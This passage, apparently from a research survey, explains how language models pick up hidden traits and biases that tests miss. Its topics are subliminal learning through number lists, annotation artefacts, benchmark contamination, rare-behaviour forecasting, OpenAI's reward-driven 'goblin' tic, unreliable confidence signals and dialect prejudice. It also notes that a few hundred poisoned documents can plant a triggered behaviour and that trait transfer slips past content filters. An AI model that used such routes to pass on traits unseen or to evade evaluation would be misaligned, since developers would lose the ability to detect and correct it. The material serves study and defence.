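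Other researchers removed the entangled tokens from the training data and found that the preference still transferred. They traced it instead to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) adds that "entanglement" can refer to at least four things, and that evidence for one does not establish the others. These include an animal and a number whose probabilities rise together, and an internal state that controls which animal the model names. Entanglement probably contributes to the effect in some models but does not fully explain it.

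### A direction in the activations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, look inside the model instead. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) to shift its behaviour. They define two:

teacher's vector = average activations with "You love cats" − average activations with a neutral instruction

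student's vector = average activations after fine-tuning − average activations before

In this account, the instruction to love cats affects the teacher much as adding the first vector would. It has meaningful effects, such as talk of cats, and meaningless ones specific to that model, such as small changes in which numbers it writes. The filter removes the meaningful effects from the data. A student with the same internals can reproduce the meaningless effects by learning to add a similar vector, which also gives it the love of cats. In a different model, the same vector would not have the same meaningless effects.

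The two vectors grew more aligned during the student's training, while a control student's vector stayed nearly unrelated to the teacher's. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote its lists, almost none of the preference transferred. Resetting the student's activations along its own vector removed more than half of the preference. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Of 16 animals, the ones that a steering vector could make Qwen prefer were mostly the ones it learned to prefer from numbers (a rank correlation of 0.75). Neither steering nor subliminal learning worked at all for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs.

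This is the best-supported explanation so far for assistants like Qwen, though part of the preference remains without the vector. Tang, Anand and Paulo found a similar correlation in Pythia, but could no longer detect it after accounting for how strongly each teacher preferred the animal.

Whether a trait is passed on can also depend on the training method and the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the small added components that LoRA trains. Transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the text around the question. In one case, Qwen named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standing instruction as in training ("You are Qwen…"), but in only 13% without it. A test that leaves out such an instruction could therefore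 miss a trait that appears in normal use.

### Random numbers without a teacher

In all these experiments, a model with the trait wrote the data or scored it. Long and Paulo (2026) used no such model in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They filled nearly 20,000 lists with uniformly random integers from 0 to 999 and trained Llama-3.2-1B to predict them. For each number in the lists, they then estimated how much training on it would push the model towards answering "elephant" rather than another animal. (A later section covers such influence estimates.) Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the model on the same lists but left out of the loss the numbers with the strongest estimated push against "elephant". These numbers stayed in the model's input, but it was not trained to predict them.

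Before training, the model named the elephant in 17% of its answers. This rose to 50% when Long and Paulo left out 10% of the numbers, 80% when they left out 27%, and 92% when they left out half. When they instead left out the most pro-elephant numbers, the rate fell to almost zero. With 27% left out, the rate for cats rose from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but the rate for polar bears barely moved. The numbers that were effective differed between models, and even between versions of the same model with different random seeds. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and do not know why the method works.

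The trait still has a source here, because the influence estimates used the answer "elephant" to choose the numbers. But the experiment shows that the numbers don't have to come from a model with the trait. Training on all the numbers, or leaving out a random selection, kept the elephant rate at about 18–21%. Chance irregularities in 20,000 lists therefore had little effect on this preference, and a large effect required choosing numbers with one answer in mind.

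### From fine-tuning to web text

The web contains more and more model-written text, and developers also use such text deliberately. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how companies keep their models' successful answers and reasoning, then mix them into later models' pretraining data. If subliminal learning works in pretraining, a corpus could pass on traits that no search of its wording would find.

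The experiments above do not test this. The language-model experiments all fine-tune a student that is already at least partly pretrained, and the handwritten-digit experiment involves no text. The closest evidence comes from Tang, Anand and Paulo, who used copies of Pythia from different points in its pretraining as teachers and students. With number lists, transfer was weak in the earlier copies and then rose sharply, at a point in pretraining that varied between models. The ability to pass on a preference developed separately from the ability to pick one up. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, a teacher from step 2,000 could influence much later copies, but later teachers had almost no influence on a student from step 2,000. A model at the very start of pretraining may therefore be fairly insensitive to such signals.

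Several other features of web text should weaken the effect. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples, and these all come from one teacher with one trait. Web pages come from people and from many models with different traits, and most of those models do not share starting weights with the model being trained. Pages also include only the words a model chose and omit its probabilities for other words, which were the signal that passed most easily between different models.

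Pretraining also adjusts all of a model's parameters. Blank and colleagues, like Nief and colleagues, saw no subliminal learning when they fine-tuned all the parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo did see it in Pythia-160M, so training all the parameters does not always prevent it, but that model is tiny by current standards.

The risk is more immediate in post-training, where a developer may train a model on the output of another that shares its base model. Filtering that output for objectionable content would not be enough, but methods that examine how the data affect a model may do better. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that the gradients from a steered teacher's data correlate with the steering vector. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrated transfer of animal preferences in eight new fine-tuning tasks and presented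 a method that identified and prevented the transfer without making the student worse at the task.

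## Why test scores and sampled answers miss these patterns

The researchers who trained models on numbers generated by an owl-loving teacher model could reveal the preference with one question because they knew what to ask. Developers usually don't know which pattern to look for. They run standard tests and read samples of answers, and they can miss a pattern that produces correct answers on the test, appears only on inputs the test leaves out, or shows up only in word counts across many answers.

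### Answering without the first sentence

The classic example comes from SNLI and MNLI, two datasets of sentence pairs for natural language inference. To build SNLI, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier to tell these three kinds apart from the workers' sentences alone. This should be impossible without the captions, but the classifier got 67% right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. On MNLI it got about 53%.

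The workers' writing habits revealed the answers. To contradict a caption, they often used words such as "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping. For a sentence that might be true, they often added a purpose, as when one worker wrote that a woman was selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". For a sentence that had to be true, they made the caption vaguer. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they included an example in which dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors". Both of those words became signs that a sentence follows from the caption. Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts.

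Gururangan and colleagues then split the test into examples that the classifier got right and examples that it got wrong. The best full model they tried, which was given both sentences, scored 93.4% on the first group, 72.7% on the second and 86.5% overall. Because 72.7% is far better than guessing, the model must have used the captions as well, but its overall score overstated its ability at inference.

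Artefacts are difficult to remove because they don't make any single example wrong. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that the answer is one of the other two. Having a language model write the sentences doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could predict the answers from half of each machine-written example. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models' writing may share some patterns.

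### The word-overlap rules

A model that reads both sentences can still use a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI used three rules about shared words, and built the HANS test around pairs in which these rules fail:

| Rule | First sentence | Sentence that the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from the first sentence's words follows | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
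| Any unbroken run of its words follows | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Any complete clause or phrase within it follows | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

They counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the first rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the first sentence, so a model could treat them as a separate pattern and keep the rule.

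BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, it nearly always answered that the second sentence follows from the first. When the second sentence didn't follow, BERT's accuracy was mostly far below the 50% expected from guessing, and it was 0% when the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom ("The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge"). People found some of the pairs hard too. Online workers got 76% right and linguists got 97%. But the online workers did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed, so they were probably not using the same rules as BERT.

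McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data. BERT now did very well on HANS, but its score on the MNLI test rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. A developer who looked only at the MNLI scores could not have known that the first model relied on word overlap and the second largely did not.

The extra training did not always teach the intended rule. In one version, the researchers kept passive sentences whose supposed active form does not follow from them, but left out those whose active form does. BERT then got every example of the missing type wrong, probably because it had learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

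### Multiple-choice tests today

Similar clues exist in the tests that developers use for current models. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right answer from the options without seeing the question. They tested it on questions that were not in its fine-tuning data:

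| Test | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (how a short scene continues) | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |

GoldenSwag's developers selected its items from an older test, HellaSwag, partly to reduce this problem. Yet the fine-tuned model did better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag (87%). GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by language models are easier to tell from the right answer.

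These figures show that shortcuts are available, but a model that sees the question may not use them. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw the options without the questions. A model can also use the options intelligently, as Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only the options from three tests. All did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions that usually have four options.

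Balepur and colleagues read 180 chains of thought that models wrote while answering ARC items without seeing the question. Some used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to infer the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer. Inferring the question takes knowledge of the subject, so a high score without the question does not by itself prove that a test is bad. This evidence depends on the written reasoning, which can differ from how a model reached its answer.

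Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The model answers freely, and a second model checks whether the answer matches a reference. On a set of mathematics problems, they measured how closely this method and multiple-choice scoring each agreed with an exact checker, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance. Their method reached 0.97 even with a very small second model. Multiple-choice scoring reached 0.26, mostly because it gave credit to models that could not produce the answer themselves.

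### Tests that overlap with the training text

A free-form question can be in the training corpus along with its answer. A model that remembers the answer can answer correctly without having the skill the question was meant to measure.

Brown and colleagues tried to remove test material from the training text for GPT-3. Their program looked for any run of 13 words that occurred both in a test and in the training text. It deleted the run and 200 characters on either side, and discarded the document if this cut it into more than ten pieces. If a run occurred in more than ten documents, the program kept it, since most such runs were stock phrases and legal boilerplate. But a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. The team discovered this only after training, when starting again would have cost too much.

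Instead, they measured the damage. They flagged every test question that shared a run of words with the training text (usually 8 to 13 words, depending on the test), then compared GPT-3's score on all the questions with its score on the clean ones. In a quarter of the tests, they flagged more than half of the questions. Most scores barely changed without the flagged questions, but a few examples show how hard the comparison is to interpret:

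| Test | Questions flagged | Score on all questions | Score on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC (questions about a passage) | 99% | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 93% | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 43% | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 |

QuAC had only 38 clean questions left. For DROP, the training text contained the passages but not the questions or answers, so the overlap revealed little about the answers. LAMBADA seemed to have a lot of real overlap, but it barely affected the score. The PIQA score was lower without the flagged questions. Brown and colleagues suspect that those questions were simply easier, rather than memorised, because a model one twenty-fifth the size, which could memorise much less, showed a similar drop. They marked the PIQA result with an asterisk, and did not report results for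 five tests that were almost entirely in the training text.

A filter for matching words also misses questions that appear in the corpus in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such questions in 1% of the pretraining text and all of the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. They found duplicates for all the questions in MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, which contains competition problems. GPT-3's 13-word filter would have removed 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates and 6% of the CodeForces ones. All the filters they tried, including those of recent models, together removed 0.6% and 11%.

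One of the MBPP programming tasks is to flatten a nested list, a standard exercise that any large collection of code will contain many times. A model that learned it from the training corpus has learned some programming. To see whether duplicates inflate scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. These models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half of the test than models trained without the reworded questions.

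This effect may be a different size in published scores. Spiesberger and colleagues found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so they used the rate for MBPP, about four duplicates of each question per 10,000 examples. They duplicated 125 questions at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the training data, and they trained the models for ten passes through that data. In a separate experiment, training on reworded MBPP tasks also raised Olmo 3's score on another programming test from 55% to 67%, so at least some of what it learned was useful beyond MBPP.

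Exact overlap between tests and training data still occurs too. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used 2024 programming test, asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, and the human-written fixes are public. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks.

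Among the 500 tasks, OpenAI also examined 138 that an older model had not solved consistently, and found that 59% of those 138 were flawed. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example because the tests required a function name that was not in the task description. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a test, but a good programmer who has not seen the fix will probably fail. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23% to 80% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. Some of the tests were too strict and others accepted incomplete fixes, so scores can be too low or too high.

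### What a thousand prompts can rule out

Even a perfect test covers only a tiny fraction of what users will type. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n random prompts include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test with 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of showing a behaviour that appears on one prompt in 100,000. If the test produces no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a rate of 0.3% would produce no failures in about 5% of such tests. This follows the rule of three, which sets the upper limit on the rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence, after n trials without a failure.

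| Prompts tested | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 behaviour | Highest rate still plausible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.003% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.001% |

In a service that answers a million prompts a day, a 0.3% failure rate means 3,000 failures a day, and a rate of one in 100,000 means ten.

This calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what users type. Many patterns depend on something specific in the input, such as an under-trained token, and a test without it will never show the pattern, however long the test is. Such a pattern may not take much text to create. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a few hundred documents can teach a model of up to 13 billion parameters a simple behaviour that appears only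 under a particular condition.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

A developer can learn more from the same number of prompts by measuring how likely each one is to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 times would almost always pass a normal test, but it is more worrying than a prompt that never gets one.

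The method looks at the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and estimates how much higher these would be in a larger set. Let p(n) be the probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

−log p(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k come from fitting the formula to the ten highest values in the test. According to this formula, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p(n) by the same factor.

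Suppose that 10 of 1,000 test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one of those has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. A developer would probably see no failures among the 1,000 test prompts, but could predict that some users will find a prompt that fails about once in 60 attempts.

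Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using generated prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low make a model seem safer than it is, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

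The method had smaller errors when the researchers varied the instructions a developer might give the model and measured how often it chose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. But their predictions never covered more than a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and they assumed that users' prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts. If a behaviour occurs only when a prompt contains a particular string, its probability may be close to zero on every prompt without that string, so testing those prompts would give no warning. The method also can't find a pattern that nobody has thought of, because someone has to specify a behaviour before measuring its probability.

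Even when researchers know which behaviour to look for, examples of it are hard to collect. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of building a program that produces realistic examples of a model's rare behaviours. No earlier training method did better than a simple baseline, which samples the model's answers, keeps the ones that show the behaviour, and fine-tunes a copy of the model on them. The baseline needs real examples to start with, and finding them takes more sampling the rarer the behaviour is.

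### The goblins

Some patterns appear often enough for many users to see them, but no single answer looks wrong. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT sounded oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%.

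A person reading samples could easily have missed the increase. Suppose the word "goblin" had appeared in one answer in 10,000 before the release (OpenAI published the increase but not the underlying rate). After a 175% rise, it would appear in 2.75 answers in 10,000, and someone who read 1,000 answers would have a 76% chance of never seeing it. In a million answers, the count would rise from about 100 to 275, far more than chance could explain. A reader who did see a goblin would probably have taken it for a harmless joke, as OpenAI points out. The company did not find the increase especially alarming at the time.

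A few months later, OpenAI's staff and users noticed many more such creatures in GPT-5.4's responses. This time, the company compared the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI reasoned that the goblins would have been spread more evenly if the model had picked up a general internet trend.

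The Nerdy instruction to use playful language explained only part of the pattern. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The cause was therefore a reward signal in post-training rather than web text.

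That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, but during training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from one setting to the other. It also describes how the habit could reinforce itself. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, and developers then use the model's answers as training examples, which makes the model more likely to mention goblins again. A search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were relevant to the conversation.

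In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of creatures fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tried the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction against it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the start of the instruction as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

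## Why a model's confidence, stated views and explanations miss them

Developers who have no test for a pattern might look for signs of it in the model's output: low confidence in a wrong answer, a prejudice revealed by a direct question, or a mention of the deciding cue in the written reasoning. Each sign helps in some cases, but all three can fail when the model has learned an association well.

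### Confidence in answers about invented people

Ni and colleagues found that models often gave popular wrong answers with high confidence. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied how such confidence arises by training models on text about 20,000 invented people. Each person had a date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. Surnames predicted these attributes, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. With probability ρ, the researchers gave a person the attribute that went with the surname. Otherwise, they drew it at random from all the possible values.

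If there are 100 cities and ρ is 0.9, a person comes from the city that goes with their surname 90.1% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 1/100). If ρ is 0, the surname is no help in guessing the city, and the best guess is right 1% of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained small models similar to GPT-2 on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, each in 50 wordings. They then changed the middle names of 2,000 of them to create new people the models had never seen, and asked where both the original and the new people were born. The models could remember the answers for the original people but had to make up the others. They tried five ways to tell remembered answers from made-up ones. One was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss on the tokens of the answer. Perplexity is 1.1 if each token had a probability of 90%, and 100 if each had a probability of 1%. Two other methods measured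 entropy, or how widely the models spread their probability over possible next tokens. The last two methods used the models' internals. One was a score based on attention (the part of the network that relates tokens to each other), and the other was a probe, which a later section explains.

When ρ was 0, some of these methods worked well. They became much less accurate as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most of them could no longer reliably separate made-up answers from remembered ones. The same happened when Wang and colleagues added the invented people to the training of an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. Perplexity becomes less useful because, at a ρ of 0, a model that has not learned a person's city has to spread its probability over many cities, while at 0.9 it can give the surname's city about 90%. That is hard to distinguish from the near-certainty of a remembered fact.

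This confidence is justified in one sense, because a guess from the surname would be right nine times out of ten if the new people followed the same rule as the old ones. The altered people don't exist, so the test counts every answer about them as made up. But the confidence doesn't show whether an answer comes from what the model learned about the person or only from the surname, and it would be just as high for the one person in ten whom the surname rule gets wrong.

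Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about people who were not in the training text. As ρ rose, the models gave this answer less often for unknown people. They also got fewer questions right about known people, mainly because they wrongly answered "I don't know". Perhaps a model that can get most answers from surnames learns less about individuals, which makes it harder for the model to tell known people from unknown ones. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million, but all of these are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models.

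### The same problem in GPT-5 and other real models

Nobody knows ρ for the facts in a real corpus. As a substitute, Wang and colleagues measured how often the names and terms in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer:

overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

When asked which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Adve was elected to in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one.

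The researchers asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers took its most common answer. When overlap was greater, the ten answers agreed more and the model rated its own confidence higher on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers could use only these two measures for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, which they accessed over the internet. For the other two models, they also tried the five methods from the first experiment. All five got worse as overlap rose, and most were barely better than chance on the questions with the highest overlap.

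Overlap is a rough proxy for a spurious correlation, because right answers also tend to appear alongside the terms in their questions. A model may know such facts better, so we would expect its confidence to rise with overlap even if nothing were wrong. That the detection methods got worse is stronger evidence, because they had to distinguish right answers from wrong ones with similar overlap.

### Why a model that generalises is confident about new cases

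Wang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that confidence must fail in this way. Each fact is a point x on a sphere with a label of +1 or −1, and the model f assigns each point a number. The sign of f(x) is the model's answer, and the absolute value |f(x)| is its confidence. In one part of the sphere, a point's position predicts its label 99% of the time, as a surname might predict a birthplace. In the other part, the labels are random, with +1 and −1 equally likely, so a model can get them right only by memorising them.

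The best prediction for a new point is the average label at its position. Where +1 is the usual label, this is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98.

The model's output f(x) is −0.98 where −1 is the usual label, and 0 among the coin flips. A confidence-based detector treats an answer as made up if |f(x)| is below some threshold, such as 0.9.

A model generalises if its predictions for new points come close to the best possible ones. Its confidence on new points where the pattern holds must therefore be about 0.98, so the detector will miss them. The proof uses Markov's inequality to go from the average error to individual cases. If f(x) is off by 0.01 on average, it is off by 0.1 or more in at most 10% of cases, so the confidence is above 0.88 in the other 90%. As the training set grows, the average error shrinks towards zero, and the detector eventually fails for any fixed threshold below 0.98.

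There are three kinds of model to consider. This is roughly how confident each would be with a lot of training data:

| Type of model | Pattern, seen in training | Pattern, new | Coin flip, seen in training | Coin flip, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns only the pattern | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Only memorises | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Memorises and generalises | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |

Detection works perfectly for the model that only memorises, but that model is useless for anything new. The model in the last row is the most like a language model, which has to remember arbitrary facts and also handle new text. We can use its confidence to detect guesses about coin flips, but not guesses that follow the pattern.

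The proof covers kernel regression, a method that predicts a point's label from training points similar to it, and very wide neural networks that behave like it. Real language models do not meet these conditions exactly, so the proof explains the experiments but does not guarantee the same failure everywhere. It also covers only detectors that use the model's confidence in its answer. A model could separately store whether it has come across a person before, although the probes in the experiments also found no reliable signal.

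### Favourable statements and harsh judgements

A model's stated view of a group may not reveal how it treats members of that group. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave language models 2,019 tweets in African American English and the same tweets in standard American English. For example, one tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up" and its counterpart began "I am so happy when I wake up".

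They put each tweet into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". None of these prompts mentioned race. Separately, they asked the models about African Americans directly. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans and with writers of the dialect:

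| Model | African Americans, by name | Writers of African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

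GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained on human feedback, but GPT-3 was not. The adjectives for the dialect averaged −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), a difference that chance could explain. The adjectives for African Americans were much more positive in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-3. Larger models also showed less prejudice when the prompt named the group, but more when it only contained the dialect.

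The dialect also affected the models' decisions. Hofmann and colleagues described hypothetical trials in which a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose a death sentence in 27.7% of cases with the dialect and 22.8% with standard English. They also matched writers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. Tests with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not fully explain the results.

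No court decides cases this way, and the models date from 2023 or earlier. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, on the same pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They still rated tweets in the dialect more negatively, and the gap grew when they were given both versions of a tweet side by side, as they might be when ranking job applicants.

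Labelling the dialect in the prompt widened the gap further, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contrary to the earlier work. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, a question post-training probably covers well, whereas Kondapally and colleagues told the model a tweet's dialect and asked it to rate the content.

### Word associations in models that pass bias tests

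GPT-4 did very well on a standard test of social bias called BBQ. When a question gave too little information to say, for example, which of two people had not worked hard enough, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, measured GPT-4 and seven other models indirectly, with a task based on the Implicit Association Test from psychology. A prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" and tells the model to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

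bias = (share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

Suppose there are seven home words and seven work words. If the model assigns six home words and two work words to Julia, and the remaining one home word and five work words to Ben, the score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1 = 0.58. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that the model followed the stereotype for every word.

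The models showed a significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. Bai and colleagues also had the models make related decisions, such as which of two people should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings. These decisions also showed significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker. In GPT-4, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7.

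GPT-4 also showed less bias when asked about one person at a time, for instance whether a female student should study science, than when asked to choose between two people. *What's Not Said Still Hurts* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that six models avoided biased answers when a question used explicit terms for a group, but not when it conveyed the same ideas through a description.

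### How post-training can leave an association in place

Post-training changes a model's answers to the kinds of prompts it includes. If raters mark down insulting answers to questions about African Americans, training makes those answers less likely. It does not directly change what the model infers from a tweet in African American English unless the training examples include such tweets. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and Standardized American English equally.

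The dialect is also rare in pretraining text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, partly because quality filters remove it more often than other text. The paper also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during post-training, tend to rate text in the dialect lower, so post-training may even strengthen the association.

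Sun, Mao and colleagues (*Aligned but Blind*, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When they asked whether the model agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or unpleasant things, post-training cut the biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when they asked the model to pair the words itself, the share of biased pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral.

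Sun and colleagues traced this to the ambiguity of "black" and "white", which can refer to races or colours. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the activations for these words from the pairing task into a prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activations from the post-trained model favoured the answer "colour", while those from the original model slightly favoured "race". Sun and colleagues suggest that post-training makes a model more careful when it detects race, but less likely to detect it in an ambiguous prompt. To test this, they inserted activations from a prompt clearly about race, and biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model to interpret the words as races lowered the figure to 42.4%.

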